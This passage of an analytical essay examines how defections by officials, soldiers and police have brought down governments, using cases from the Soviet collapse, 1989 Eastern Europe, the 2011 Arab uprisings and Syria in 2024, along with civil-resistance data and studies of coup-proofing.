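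An invented ministry shows how this could work. It supervises 100 factory directors and can prosecute five a year. A director who takes over his factory gains 10 if he gets away with it and loses 20 if the ministry prosecutes him. If n directors do it, where n is at least five, each faces a 5/n chance of prosecution, so his expected gain is

**10(1 − 5/n) − 20(5/n) = 10 − 150/n**

This is positive only if n is greater than 15, so a director will steal if he expects at least 15 others to, and stay honest otherwise. If reforms leave the ministry able to prosecute only two directors a year, the formula becomes 10 − 60/n, and six others are enough. The number needed to start a run has fallen by more than half, even if the directors are no greedier than before.

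The Komsomol, the Communist youth league, was one of the organisations Solnick studied. In the late 1980s its officials began moving its money and property into commercial ventures, and it dissolved itself in September 1991.

The comparison with a bank is imperfect because Soviet officials were taking state property, whereas depositors withdraw their own money. The officials needed another authority to recognise their claims, and the governments of the republics could do this.

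### How the republics took over

Russia had declared its sovereignty in June 1990 and begun to limit the force of Soviet laws on its territory, especially in finance. During 1991, it and other republics held back much of the tax revenue they owed the central government, which printed money to cover the shortfall and so made inflation worse. A tax official could take part just by sending the money to a different account. Many Soviet officials kept working but for a different government, whereas Iran's civil servants had gone on strike.

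During the coup, Yeltsin issued decrees that put the Union's executive bodies in Russia under his authority, including the KGB and the defence and interior ministries. He also claimed all Union property on Russian territory. He told parliament that Gorbachev had already agreed to transfer the enterprises that week, so this part of the change had begun before the coup.

Most local officials waited to see who would win. Yeltsin's government later found that nearly 70% of local Communist Party committees had either backed the plotters or tried to stay neutral. After the coup failed, Yeltsin banned the party in Russia and began appointing the heads of regional administrations.

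Ukraine's parliament declared independence on 24 August, and the Union recognised the independence of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 6 September. That autumn, a division of KGB special troops near Kharkov applied to join the new Ukrainian army without asking Moscow, according to The New York Review of Books. In November Russia took over the Union's finance ministry and stopped paying for many other Union ministries. On 1 December more than 90% of voters in Ukraine supported independence. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

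Russia had about 51% of the Soviet population and Ukraine almost 20%. Population is only a crude guide to where officials worked, but these shares suggest that most of the administration had come under governments that no longer obeyed the Union.

The high command accepted the break-up partly because it expected the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association that replaced the Soviet Union, to keep a joint army. Ukraine refused to take part and in January 1992 began to take over the forces on its territory, so several hundred thousand soldiers came to serve a different state without leaving their bases.

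Historians disagree about how closely the failed coup and the break-up were connected. Dunlop, in *The August 1991 Coup and Its Impact on Soviet Politics*, describes the events of December as the direct result of changes that began with the coup's failure. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) argues for treating the two separately, and notes that Russia's revolution of February 1917 did not make the October revolution inevitable either. The coup's failure discredited the party, the KGB and the army command, the institutions most likely to defend the Union. But it did not force Ukrainians to vote for independence, and the republics had been withholding taxes for months before the coup.

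### Leipzig and Bucharest in 1989

Soldiers responded in very different ways to two earlier revolutions in the Soviet bloc. In Leipzig, East Germany, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October 1989. The authorities had assembled several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and many marchers expected a massacre. The acting local party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, asked Berlin for instructions, did not get a clear answer in time and pulled his forces back. The forces stayed under his command and did not join the protesters.

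The march showed other East Germans that they could protest without being shot. This mattered because, as Kuran argued, many had been hiding their discontent. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. The more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers stationed in East Germany stayed in their barracks throughout.

In Romania, the army first fought for the government. On 17 December soldiers fired on crowds in Timișoara, and on the night of the 21st security forces killed protesters in Bucharest. The next morning state radio and television announced that the defence minister, Vasile Milea, had killed himself, but many soldiers believed that the country's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had ordered his death. The general who took over, Victor Stănculescu, sent the troops back to barracks. Ceaușescu fled by helicopter around noon, and the army then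 openly joined his opponents. More than 1,000 people died in the revolution, most of them after he fled, in fighting where soldiers often did not know who was shooting at them.

A few men made the decision for thousands both in Leipzig, where nobody in the force had to change sides, and in Romania, where almost the whole army did. Some of Hackenberg's men might have refused an order to attack, but he never gave one. Romania's soldiers obeyed orders to shoot on 17 December, but that was a poor guide to what they would do on the 22nd.

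### Was defection only a symptom?

One could reply that officials joined the republics because the Soviet Union was already collapsing. By 1991 food and medicine were scarce, and factories lacked the cash to pay wages. Gorbachev had also let Eastern Europe go without a fight, so republic leaders had little reason to fear him.

The economic part of this argument explains why officials wanted to leave, but not why they could. A famine in North Korea killed hundreds of thousands of people in the 1990s, and the government survived because its soldiers and officials kept obeying. The Soviet economic crisis was also partly a result of defection, since the Union would have printed less money if the republics had paid their taxes. Similarly, withdrawals can ruin a sound bank, and it is then hard to prove that the bank was sound before the run.

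The point about force is stronger, especially for 1989. If Gorbachev had ordered the Soviet troops in East Germany to stop the protests, many would probably have obeyed, since Soviet troops obeyed orders in Tbilisi that year and in Vilnius in January 1991, where fourteen people died. But those operations also show that he was not always restrained. He allowed some violence, or failed to prevent it, and then avoided responsibility, which made officers less willing to act the next time.

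After August 1991, what Gorbachev was willing to do mattered less. Yeltsin had replaced the commanders of the Moscow and Leningrad military districts, and Ukraine was building its own army. Gorbachev could have ordered Soviet soldiers to hold the country together, but by December the Union depended on Yeltsin's Russia for the money to pay them.

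## Why did defections topple some Arab governments in 2011 and not others?

On 14 January 2011, Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, fled the country after about 170 men mutinied. In Syria, tens of thousands of soldiers deserted over the following eighteen months, but President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until December 2024. Bou Nassif points out in *Endgames* that peaceful crowds from many social groups demanded regime change in all six countries he studies, but the armed forces responded in very different ways.

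The table compares the six countries. Its army sizes for Tunisia, Libya and Syria come from Silverman's *The Arab Military in the Arab Spring*. The early defection shares for Libya and Syria rest on estimates by rebel commanders, who had reason to exaggerate. Police figures are patchy, and a dash means there is no usable figure.

| Country | Army; police | Who changed sides or stood aside | Approximate share | Foreign intervention | Outcome |
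|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 50,000; size disputed | Special units of the police and National Guard, 14 January 2011 | 170 men, equal to 0.3% of the army | None | President fled that day |
| Egypt | 450,000; 350,000–450,000 riot police | The high command, 31 January to 11 February 2011 | Few individuals, then the whole army | None | President resigned and the generals took over |
| Libya | 50,000; – | Mostly eastern units, from February 2011 | 12% in a week, perhaps 20–40% in a month | NATO bombed government forces from 19 March | Regime lost the capital in August |
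| Yemen | About 67,000; a similar number of paramilitaries | General Ali Mohsen's division, 21 March 2011 | Large, but not reliably known | Gulf states brokered the president's exit | President agreed to leave in November |
| Bahrain | About 8,000; 11,000 | Almost nobody | Close to 0% | Gulf troops and police supported the king | Monarchy survived |
| Syria | 300,000; – | Individuals and small groups, from spring 2011 | 3–5% by October 2011, 17–33% by September 2012 | Iran, Hezbollah and later Russia fought for the government | Regime survived until December 2024 |

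### Eleven men and an airport

Tunisia's army chief, General Rachid Ammar, stayed loyal until the end, according to New Lines Magazine's *How Disinformation Fueled the Tunisian Revolution*. His soldiers guarded ruling-party offices, which freed the police to confront the crowds, and defended the routes to the presidential palace and the interior ministry. Early accounts credited the army with the revolution's success, saying that Ammar had refused an order to shoot protesters. Silverman accepts this story, but it was a rumour. According to Tadros, in *The Story of the Tunisian Revolution*, an opposition website later admitted spreading it to sow mistrust within the regime.

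Tadros, following an hour-by-hour investigation by two Tunisian journalists, writes that the rebels came from the police. Lieutenant Colonel Samir Tarhouni, head of the interior ministry's counterterrorism unit, was guarding the ministry on 14 January as a large crowd approached. He expected to have to choose between shooting civilians and letting them reach the weapons inside. Then he learned that the Trabelsis, the president's widely hated in-laws, were at the airport trying to leave. He was furious that they would escape while his men did the killing and took the blame.

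Tarhouni took eleven men to the airport, arrived at 2:35 p.m. and detained the family. The rest of his unit joined him at about three. He told the airport director that he had "orders from above", and he told the same lie to the commanders of two other special units when he asked them for help. One sent forty men at once. By the time Tarhouni admitted that he had no orders, he had 170 men, and the other commanders were too involved to back out.

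The head of the presidential guard, General Ali Seriati, could not believe that a police officer would do this on his own, and he suspected an Islamist plot. He also worried about a helicopter near the palace, which was in fact one he had requested that morning. The National Guard had more than 300 men at a base near the airport, and Seriati feared they would stop the president's plane from leaving. Ben Ali had planned only to send his family to Saudi Arabia, but he decided to go with them and come back later.

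Before the plane took off, the third-ranking officer of the presidential guard, Sami Sik Salem, learned that Ben Ali had left the palace but had not reached his private residence. He phoned the prime minister, said that the president had fled and told him that he was now responsible for the country. The prime minister announced on television that he was temporarily taking over the presidency, then assured Ben Ali by phone that he could return whenever he wanted. The army arrested Tarhouni that evening and planned to let the Trabelsis go, but dropped that plan after Tarhouni's men put videos of their capture online. Ben Ali wanted to fly back that night, but his pilot saw the news and refused.

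The mutineers could not have held the airport for long, since the army had already sent special forces to confront them. They succeeded because nobody in the palace knew how small the mutiny was. The 300 men at the nearby base had not rebelled, but the possibility that they might was enough to affect the president's decision. On a quiet day, the same 170 men would probably have ended up in prison, but after four weeks of protests, the president's advisers were ready to believe they faced a large revolt.

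The army seems to have obeyed Ben Ali, but it is less clear that it was loyal to him. According to Good Authority, he does not seem to have asked the army to fire on protesters, and most people believe it would have refused. By some accounts, Ammar also ignored an order to crush the airport mutiny, although the defence minister denied giving one. Some scholars therefore still think the army played a large part in Ben Ali's fall.

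### Egypt's generals

In Egypt, crowds overwhelmed the riot police on 28 January 2011, and President Hosni Mubarak sent in the army. Three days later the army announced that it would not use force against the people's "legitimate demands". Soldiers detained and tortured some protesters, so the army was not neutral throughout. Mubarak resigned on 11 February, and a council of generals took power.

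Hardly any Egyptian soldiers had deserted, yet Mubarak had lost an army of 450,000 in a single decision by its commanders.

Silverman argues that the generals dropped Mubarak to protect their businesses. Common but very uncertain estimates put the military's share of Egypt's economy at 20–40%, and Mubarak's market reforms had exposed military businesses to competition. Silverman's evidence is that the generals tried over the next eighteen months to hold on to power at the expense of elected politicians. That shows they valued their privileges, but not that Mubarak's reforms turned them against him. They might have kept him if they had thought he could survive.

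### Who left and who stayed

Libya and Syria both had armies in which a favoured minority held the senior posts and other groups filled the ranks. Both governments ordered brutal repression, but Libya's army disintegrated far faster. According to the rebels, Libya lost 6,000 of its 50,000 soldiers in about a week, while Syria lost 10,000–15,000 of 300,000 in about seven months. Silverman compares only the period before NATO intervened, so NATO's bombing can't explain the difference.

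He attributes the difference to how closely each ruler watched his soldiers. Muammar Gaddafi purged and rotated his officers and let senior ones communicate only by letter, but he monitored ordinary units poorly. He also left arms depots and aircraft in the hands of people from groups he had excluded from power. Whole units could therefore change sides with their weapons, and two pilots flew their jets to Malta.

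In Syria, a retired general told CNN that a company of 20 soldiers would include an undercover agent, who could execute an officer merely for seeming likely to defect. Officers from Assad's own Alawite minority controlled the weapons stores and nearly the whole air force. Soldiers usually defected alone or in small groups, without heavy weapons. This pattern supports defectors' accounts of how dangerous it was to leave, although they have an obvious reason to stress the danger, since it excuses the years they stayed.

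A rebel commander said that 60,000 Syrian soldiers, more than Libya's entire army, had defected by February 2012. Another rebel general had put the total at 20,000 only a month earlier, so neither figure deserves much trust. Al Jazeera's website kept a count of defectors as if it showed how close the regime was to falling. But in July 2014, Florence Gaub observed in a Carnegie Endowment commentary that the army was still standing and was winning back territory.

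Libya shows that a ruler can lose much of his army and keep fighting if the right units stay loyal. Gaddafi's 10,000 elite troops, commanded by his sons, mostly did. In the first month he lost perhaps 20–40% of the army, but his remaining forces were threatening to retake Benghazi, the centre of the revolt, when NATO began bombing. Rebel commanders claimed that he had lost 80% by the end of May. That would leave 10,000 troops, which matches the size of the elite units. The remaining troops held Tripoli for almost three more months under air attack. Without NATO's intervention, Gaddafi might well have stayed in power.

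In Yemen, General Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar took his First Armoured Division, based in the capital, over to the opposition after gunmen killed about 50 protesters there in March 2011. But President Ali Abdullah Saleh's son commanded the Republican Guard, and his nephews led other security forces. The two sides faced each other across the city for months, each strong enough to keep the other from winning quickly. Saleh stayed in office even after a bomb badly burned him in June. In November, under pressure from the Gulf states and the United States, he agreed to leave in return for immunity.

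Bahrain's Sunni royal family had filled its security forces with Sunnis, including recruits from abroad, in a country where most citizens are Shia. In March 2011 Saudi Arabia sent about 1,000 soldiers and the United Arab Emirates about 500 police. They mostly guarded important sites while Bahrain's own forces cleared the protesters' camp. The reinforcements probably mattered less for their firepower than because they showed Bahraini soldiers who were thinking of defecting that the king's allies would keep his side from running out of men.

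Family and sectarian ties kept the rulers' guards loyal in Libya, Yemen, Bahrain and Syria. Ben Ali in Tunisia and Mubarak in Egypt had no comparable group of armed relatives, and both fell within a month. Gaddafi in Libya and Saleh in Yemen still lost power, with their guards largely intact, because foreign governments turned against them. The king of Bahrain and Assad in Syria had loyal guards and foreign protectors, and they survived the uprisings.

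### Coup-proofing, institutions or expectations?

Bou Nassif explains the armies' responses to the 2011 uprisings by how rulers had tried to prevent coups. If a ruler recruits from his own ethnic group, officers of every rank may fear what will happen to them if he falls. If he enriches only the generals, the junior officers who have to lead the shooting have little reason to kill for him. If he builds up the police as a rival force, the army may unite in resentment of the police. These arrangements can last for decades because powerful people come to depend on them, so they can still determine how an army responds to protesters long after they were set up.

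This fits Syria and Bahrain well. It also explains Egypt better than the generals' business interests alone, since even a general who wanted to keep Mubarak might have doubted that his captains would shoot. It fits Tunisia less well. Ben Ali favoured the police and neglected the army, so the army should have turned on him first, but the open mutiny began in an elite police unit. Tadros blames a different effect of coup-proofing. Ben Ali had set up several agencies with overlapping tasks and chosen leaders who disliked one another, so when Tarhouni claimed to have orders, nobody could easily check. The defence minister spent the crisis trying to stop a coup that he wrongly believed Seriati was plotting.

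Political scientists use the term "dictator's endgame" for the moment when peaceful protesters demand that a dictator leave, the police can't contain them, and he turns to the army as his last defence. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) found forty such cases between 1946 and 2014. The army initially repressed the protests in 19 cases, shifted its loyalty in 15 and staged a coup in six. The paper counts an army as having shifted its loyalty even if it only stayed in barracks.

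Croissant and colleagues separate desertions by individuals from the army's decision as an institution. This helps with Egypt, where the army made one decision and few soldiers deserted. But they classify Libya, Yemen, Bahrain and Syria all as repression, even though two of those four leaders lost power within a year and two did not. Bou Nassif also rejects their starting assumption that an army usually acts as one body. The evidence from Libya and Yemen supports him, because parts of each army fought on opposite sides. Tunisia is a problem for both accounts because sources disagree about why Ben Ali left. Croissant and colleagues write that the army signalled its support for the protesters and induced him to accept exile, while Tadros writes that he left because of a police mutiny and expected to return.

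The sociologist Jean-Baptiste Gallopin focuses on what soldiers expected each other to do. He reconstructed the events in Tunisia from interviews and a leaked 1,200-page judicial investigation. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *When Militaries Turn Against Authoritarians* (2025), he found that Tarhouni's messages to other commanders mattered far more than old resentments in the ranks. In his account, large and persistent protests first make the regime's fall seem possible. Officers then try to work out what their colleagues will do, often from poor or false information, and follow them one after another. They want to avoid killing civilians or fighting each other, and nobody wants to be the only one on the losing side. His explanation is close to Singh's account of coups.

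Gallopin (2018), in *Fear, Violence, and Restraint*, argues that such sequences cast doubt on explanations based on officers' interests or the balance of force. On this point he and Bou Nassif disagree. If Bou Nassif is right, a well-informed observer could have predicted in 2010 roughly how each army would behave. Gallopin's argument implies that the same institutions could have produced a different result if Tarhouni's friend at the airport had not answered the phone.

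Gallopin better explains why Ben Ali left that afternoon, but he has studied Tunisia much more closely than the other five countries. Bou Nassif can explain why a similar phone call would have been far less likely to work in Damascus, where the other commanders had more to fear from Assad's fall. Six countries are too few to settle the dispute, particularly when the explanations have so many parts. Silverman explains four countries with five factors, which could be made to fit almost any set of outcomes.

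### Eleven days in Syria

Assad's army is another test, because its sectarian structure was largely the same in 2024 as in 2011. On 27 November 2024 the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) attacked from its base in north-western Syria, leading other insurgents. It took Aleppo on 29 November and Hama on 5 December, and by 8 December Assad had fled. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the insurgents were surprised by how little resistance they met.

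Nobody knows how many soldiers fought, but some certainly did. Syria Revisited's *Those Who Fought and Those Who Fled* used videos and death notices to trace individual units. It found that the 30th Republican Guard Division, which held most of the Aleppo front, suffered heavy casualties in the first days before probably retreating towards Hama. Elsewhere, soldiers changed into civilian clothes and went home. A US official told Reuters that others had changed sides or crossed into Iraq (*How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*, 2024).

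The army's size is also unknown. It had 130,000 personnel in 2020, less than half its strength in 2011, but by 2024 many of them existed only on paper. Officers took bribes to let soldiers stay at home, or sent them away and kept their salaries. Farhan al-Khouli, a conscript, told Reuters that his outpost had three men instead of nine, and that his brigade had 60 of its 80 men. An Iraqi militia commander knew of a platoon that had eight of its 30 men. If the whole army had been as short of men as the platoon, it would have had about 35,000 soldiers, compared with about 98,000 if it had been like the brigade, and that range is too wide for any percentage of deserters to mean much.

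Khouli's commander phoned to tell him that rebels were coming and he must fight. Khouli switched his phone to airplane mode, dropped his rifle and left. On the road he looked back and saw other soldiers following. He said that once they saw one person flee, "everyone started to toss their weapons and run". Granovetter's model of personal thresholds describes this kind of chain reaction.

Other soldiers left because they were told to. A man who had served on the Idlib front said in Middle East Forum's *The Alawite Insurgency in Syria* that his unit was ordered by radio to withdraw, and that food, fuel and ammunition had stopped arriving. Al Majalla's *Revealed* also reports withdrawal orders at Aleppo, but describes what followed as mass desertion rather than an organised retreat. Documents published in Daraj's *“Strategic Redeployment” or Retreat* (2025) show that security agencies were calling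 for "redeployment" while the military was ordering soldiers to be ready for battle. A soldier who went south could have been deserting or following orders, and might not have known which he was doing.

Some of the orders may have been fake. The government said hackers had broken into its military communications. New Lines Magazine's *How a Spyware App Compromised Assad's Army* reports that attackers used a phone app to exploit soldiers' vulnerabilities before the offensive, and suggests that this may have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but the soldiers also had plenty of other reasons to leave, since they were hungry and their units were half-empty and had no fuel.

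Khouli earned 500,000 Syrian pounds a month, or about $40, and sometimes spent all of it on food because others had stolen the army's rations. The government roughly doubled military pay in 2021, but inflation and the falling currency soon erased the increase. Officers were angry too. A serving intelligence officer told Reuters that resentment had spread to senior Alawites over the previous year or so.

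These problems had built up over years, but the front lines had barely moved since 2020, so Assad had little chance to find out how many of his soldiers would still fight. The desertions of 2011 and 2012 had been visible, but bribery hid the later losses from him, because an officer who was collecting absent men's pay would not report them missing.

Most of the foreign forces that had compensated for the army's weakness had also left. Iranian advisers and their allies had run much of the army's operational command. Many Iranians left in the spring of 2024 after Israeli air strikes, and most of Hezbollah's fighters left in October for the war in Lebanon. Three commanders told Middle East Eye that the Iranian field command ordered its remaining forces off the front lines near Aleppo within days of the attack. Russia still bombed the rebels, but the army had no effective ground troops to take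 advantage of the strikes.

Iran's departure can't fully explain the Syrian army's collapse. Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army* notes that in early 2020 Assad's forces advanced in northern Hama and southern Idlib with very little Iranian or Hezbollah support. They had constant Russian air strikes and surveillance, and Russians helped selected units fight at night. So the army could still attack in 2020 with enough foreign help. By late 2024 Russia was busy in Ukraine, and no other ally took its place.

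Researchers disagree about how much these outside changes mattered. *The Epochal Collapse* (2026) argues that five regional and international crises between 2019 and 2024 combined to bring Assad down, and that outside conditions often decide civil wars in deeply divided countries. Niakooee and Mousavi Kordmiri (2025), in *The reasons behind the different outcomes of power struggle in Syria*, give more weight to domestic causes, especially the erosion of the army and the loss of support among minorities. Souhail Belhadj Klaz, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, says that the regime's own security system collapsed, so the rebels did not really topple it.

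The hardest thing to explain is why nobody defended Damascus. In *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, Sayigh (2024) agrees with other analysts that Assad still had loyal, well-trained troops who could have held the capital for a while. His senior commanders first tried to form new defensive lines and then did nothing. Sayigh thinks Assad had broken an unspoken bargain with the Alawites, who had lost tens of thousands of men defending him and were getting poorer every year. The commanders may finally have given up when they realised he could no longer bring in foreign troops or money.

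If Sayigh is right, sectarian recruitment secures loyalty only while the favoured group still gets something in return. That would qualify Bou Nassif's theory, not refute it, because his book is about peaceful uprisings and Assad faced an armed offensive. In 2011 Alawite officers could expect to win with foreign help. In 2024 they had just as much reason to fear the rebels, but much less reason to think that fighting would keep the rebels out of Damascus.

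Syria's generals did not take power themselves, as Egypt's had. Sayigh's explanation is that Assad had tied the army so closely to himself and his community that it had no independent position, whereas Egypt's army had its own businesses and leadership and could do without Mubarak. Three days after Assad fled, the HTS leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa, told Reuters that he would dissolve the security forces.

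## Do studies of many uprisings show a common threshold?

The six Arab uprisings of 2011 are too few to show whether governments tend to fall once a certain share of their forces has defected. Political scientists have catalogued hundreds of uprisings since 1900, but the best-known dataset records only whether a large defection happened, not how many soldiers took part.

### What the campaign data record

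The dataset grew out of a dispute at a 2006 workshop. Erica Chenoweth doubted that unarmed resistance works better than armed revolt, because the evidence was mostly a list of famous successes. Another participant, Maria Stephan, challenged Chenoweth to design a test, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to bring down a regime, end an occupation or win secession. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Each campaign appears once, in the year it peaked. A campaign counts as a success if it achieved its goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

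The data record defection only as yes or no. A yes requires "large-scale, systematic breakdowns in the execution of a regime's orders", so troops who refuse orders in large numbers count even if they don't join the other side. Routine desertion by individuals does not count, and neither do civil servants who change their loyalties. An army that lost 10% of its men and one that lost 60% could both be recorded as a yes, so the data don't show what share defected.

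The data do allow an estimate of how much defection matters. Among 94 nonviolent campaigns, defection multiplied the odds of success over failure by 46.51. Among 173 violent campaigns, the multiplier was 2.10, which was not statistically significant. If a type of campaign normally has one success for every two failures, a success rate of 33%, multiplying those odds by 46.51 gives about 23 successes for every failure, or 96%. Defection would make such a campaign about three times as likely to succeed. Stephan and Chenoweth therefore misread the odds ratio when they write that defections made nonviolent campaigns "forty-six times more likely to succeed".

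The effect on nonviolent campaigns is probably real, but the size of the multiplier is also very uncertain. Stephan and Chenoweth give no confidence interval, only a significance level of 1%. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a result significant at that level could have a 95% interval as wide as about 2.5 to 860.

Many campaigns also succeeded without large defections. Such defections were recorded in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth note that in many of the East European revolutions of 1989, civilians and officials changed their loyalties but the security forces did not. In Leipzig, the forces were obeying their commander when they withdrew.

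Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections, since soldiers have less to fear from an unarmed crowd. Their estimate implies that the odds of defection are about 1.5 times as high in nonviolent campaigns, but it was not statistically significant (95% interval roughly 0.9 to 2.6). However, Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) report in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* that nonviolent tactics are much more likely to cause defection.

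Much of this disagreement seems to come from different definitions of "defection". Gates and colleagues include soldiers who stand idly by. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) separated the kinds of disloyalty and found that nonviolent campaigns made shirking, public criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and side-switching were more likely in violent campaigns. This makes sense because a soldier facing rebels may die if he stays, and the rebels can use his rifle, whereas a soldier facing a peaceful crowd can often just do nothing. An average over all these kinds of disloyalty hides the difference. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a dataset on the subject.

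The choice of campaigns is another weakness. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data may omit movements that were crushed early, and they asked experts to suggest failures they had missed. The encyclopedia entry *3.5% rule* reports Alexei Anisin's argument that the data still omit failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, and treat some campaigns that used sticks, stones and burning cars as nonviolent. Chenoweth and a colleague have since released corrected versions of the data.

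### The 3.5% rule

The best-known percentage in this research refers to protesters, not soldiers. In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth observed that no government in the data had survived once 3.5% of the population took part in a campaign's peak event. In a hypothetical country with 50 million people and an army of 200,000, that would be 1.75 million protesters, almost nine times the size of the army. Chenoweth's observation does not imply that the government would fall if 3.5% of the army, or 7,000 soldiers, defected.

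According to Commons Library, the figure counts only people present at a single event, usually a mass demonstration, not everyone who took part in the campaign. For armed campaigns, it is based on the largest number of fighters.

Robson (2019), in *The '3.5% rule'*, wrote that protests involving at least 3.5% of the population had "never failed to bring about change". Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the rule a tendency rather than a law. The uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Harvard Magazine also lists Brunei as an exception. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%.

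Chenoweth also warns that organisation, momentum and leadership are probably as important as numbers, and often come before large crowds. A huge crowd may therefore be partly a sign that a movement was already winning. No movement in the original data was aiming for 3.5%, because the figure was not yet known. Campaigners who now reach it through a few weeks of online publicity may lack the years of organising that produced such crowds in the past.

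Any rule drawn from the twentieth century may also be out of date. The success rate of civil resistance fell from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% after 2010, and Chenoweth thinks a decline in defections, especially by security forces, is an important reason. In Belgrade in 2000, Serbian police ignored an order to fire on the crowd, and some later explained that they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in it. Having learned from such cases, governments train police to resist the impulse to disobey, purge officers whose loyalty is in doubt and bring in foreigners, who are unlikely to know any of the protesters.

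### Soldiers who leave because the regime is falling

Knowing the exact percentage of each army that defected would not be enough to determine how much defection it takes to topple a government. Soldiers prefer not to fight for the losing side, so many defect because they expect the government to fall. Defection and collapse would then tend to occur together even if defection did little to cause the collapse.

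Suppose there are 200 uprisings. In 100 of them, the government is weak and has a 90% chance of falling, whatever the soldiers do. In the other 100, the government is strong and has a 10% chance of falling, again whatever the soldiers do. Soldiers can usually, but not always, tell whether a government is weak, so they defect from 80 of the weak governments and 10 of the strong ones.

| | Weak governments | Strong governments | Total that fall |
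|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers defect | 72 of 80 fall | 1 of 10 falls | 73 of 90 (81%) |
| Soldiers stay | 18 of 20 fall | 9 of 90 fall | 27 of 110 (25%) |

Defection has no effect in this example. Weak governments fall 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time, with or without defection. But a researcher who saw only the last column couldn't tell which governments were weak, and would find that collapse was more than three times as common with defection and its odds 13 times as high.

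Stephan and Chenoweth adjusted for several signs of weakness or strength, such as how democratic the country was and whether foreign states helped either side, but these can't capture everything a soldier sees. They also counted any large defection up to the end of the campaign. Romania's army openly joined the revolution only after Ceaușescu had fled, but under this rule it could still count as a defection that accompanied a success. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design can't establish causality, because it leaves out the order of events.

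The bias can also run the other way. A ruler who expects his troops to refuse an order may resign without giving it. The data would then show a government that fell without a defection, even though the ruler resigned because he expected one.

Defection cannot always be classed as only a cause or only a symptom of a government's collapse. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* describes it as both a reaction to an uprising's likely success and something that makes success more likely. If every soldier leaves only because he expects the others to leave, their leaving still causes the government to fall. To measure the effect of defection separately, a researcher would need events that changed soldiers' behaviour without changing anything else about the government. A false report that reached only some garrisons would be ideal, but there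 have been few such cases.

### How rulers raise the threshold

Rulers can change the threshold they inherit. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied how the regimes in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves after a period when coups were common. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Syria had been one of the most coup-prone countries in the world, but Hafez al-Assad, who took power in 1970, was still in office when Quinlivan wrote.

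Quinlivan found the same five elements of coup-proofing in all three countries:

- relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of the ruler's sect in the posts that matter most in a coup
- a second army, parallel to the regular one
- several security agencies that watch the army and each other
- technical expertise in the regular army
- enough money to pay for the rest

The second army is a form of counterbalancing. In Quinlivan's account, it has to be able to fight disloyal forces near the places the regime must hold, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. In the late 1990s Iraq had six Republican Guard divisions alongside 18 regular ones. Saudi Arabia built bases for its regular army along the borders, while the National Guard's main garrisons lay between those bases and the capital.

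A loyal guard can raise the threshold a lot. In an invented capital with 5,000 regular soldiers nearby, just over 2,500 rebels outnumber the loyal troops if nobody stands aside. If 4,500 stand aside, just over 250 are enough. The ruler then adds a guard of 3,000 men who will certainly fight for him. If nobody stands aside, the plotters now need more than 4,000 of the 5,000 regulars, or 80%. If 4,500 stand aside, the remaining 500 can't outnumber the guard even if they all rebel, so the plotters can no longer take power by acting while most soldiers wait.

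A ruler from a minority community can have too few people he trusts to put down a widespread revolt. In Syria, the ruler's community, the Alawites, made up 12% of the population. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had served, there would have been 13.7 of them for every 1,000 Syrians, whereas the conflict in Northern Ireland had required about 20 members of the security forces per 1,000 people. A minority regime facing a widespread revolt therefore has to arm people outside its own community.

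Quinlivan's evidence is the survival of three heavily protected regimes, which he did not compare with similar regimes that fell. He also thought coup-proofing weakened the regular armies. A foreign invasion toppled Saddam Hussein four years after the article appeared, and the Assad family's government collapsed in 2024 with most of its protective structure still in place.

In a book based on a much larger sample, covering 110 countries over fifty years, the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coups were less likely to succeed where rulers counterbalanced the army with presidential guards, militarised police or militias. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), she used sixteen case studies to compare two possible explanations, that counterweights make it harder for plotters to coordinate across several forces and that they give some soldiers a reason to resist. She concluded that resistance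 was the main reason. This agrees with Matthews's finding that plotters are less likely to capture leaders who have presidential guards.

Counterweights also create risks. Regular soldiers resent them, and the resentment can provoke new coup attempts. If the counterweights resist an attempt, a short coup can become a civil war. In an early paper summarised by Hamilton College, De Bruin found that counterbalancing frequently provoked the coups it was supposed to prevent. A reviewer of her book, writing on the site of PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was also unimpressed by counterbalancing's record of preventing coups.

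The findings that counterbalancing provokes coups and that it protects rulers are compatible, because the first concerns how often coups are attempted and the second how often they succeed. To use invented figures, suppose a ruler faces a 10% chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of attempts succeed. His yearly risk of losing power this way is 5%. If a new counterbalancing guard raises the chance of an attempt to 12% but lowers the success rate to 30%, his risk falls to 3.6%. If the guard causes so much anger that the chance of an attempt reaches 18%, with the success rate still at 30%, his risk rises to 5.4%.

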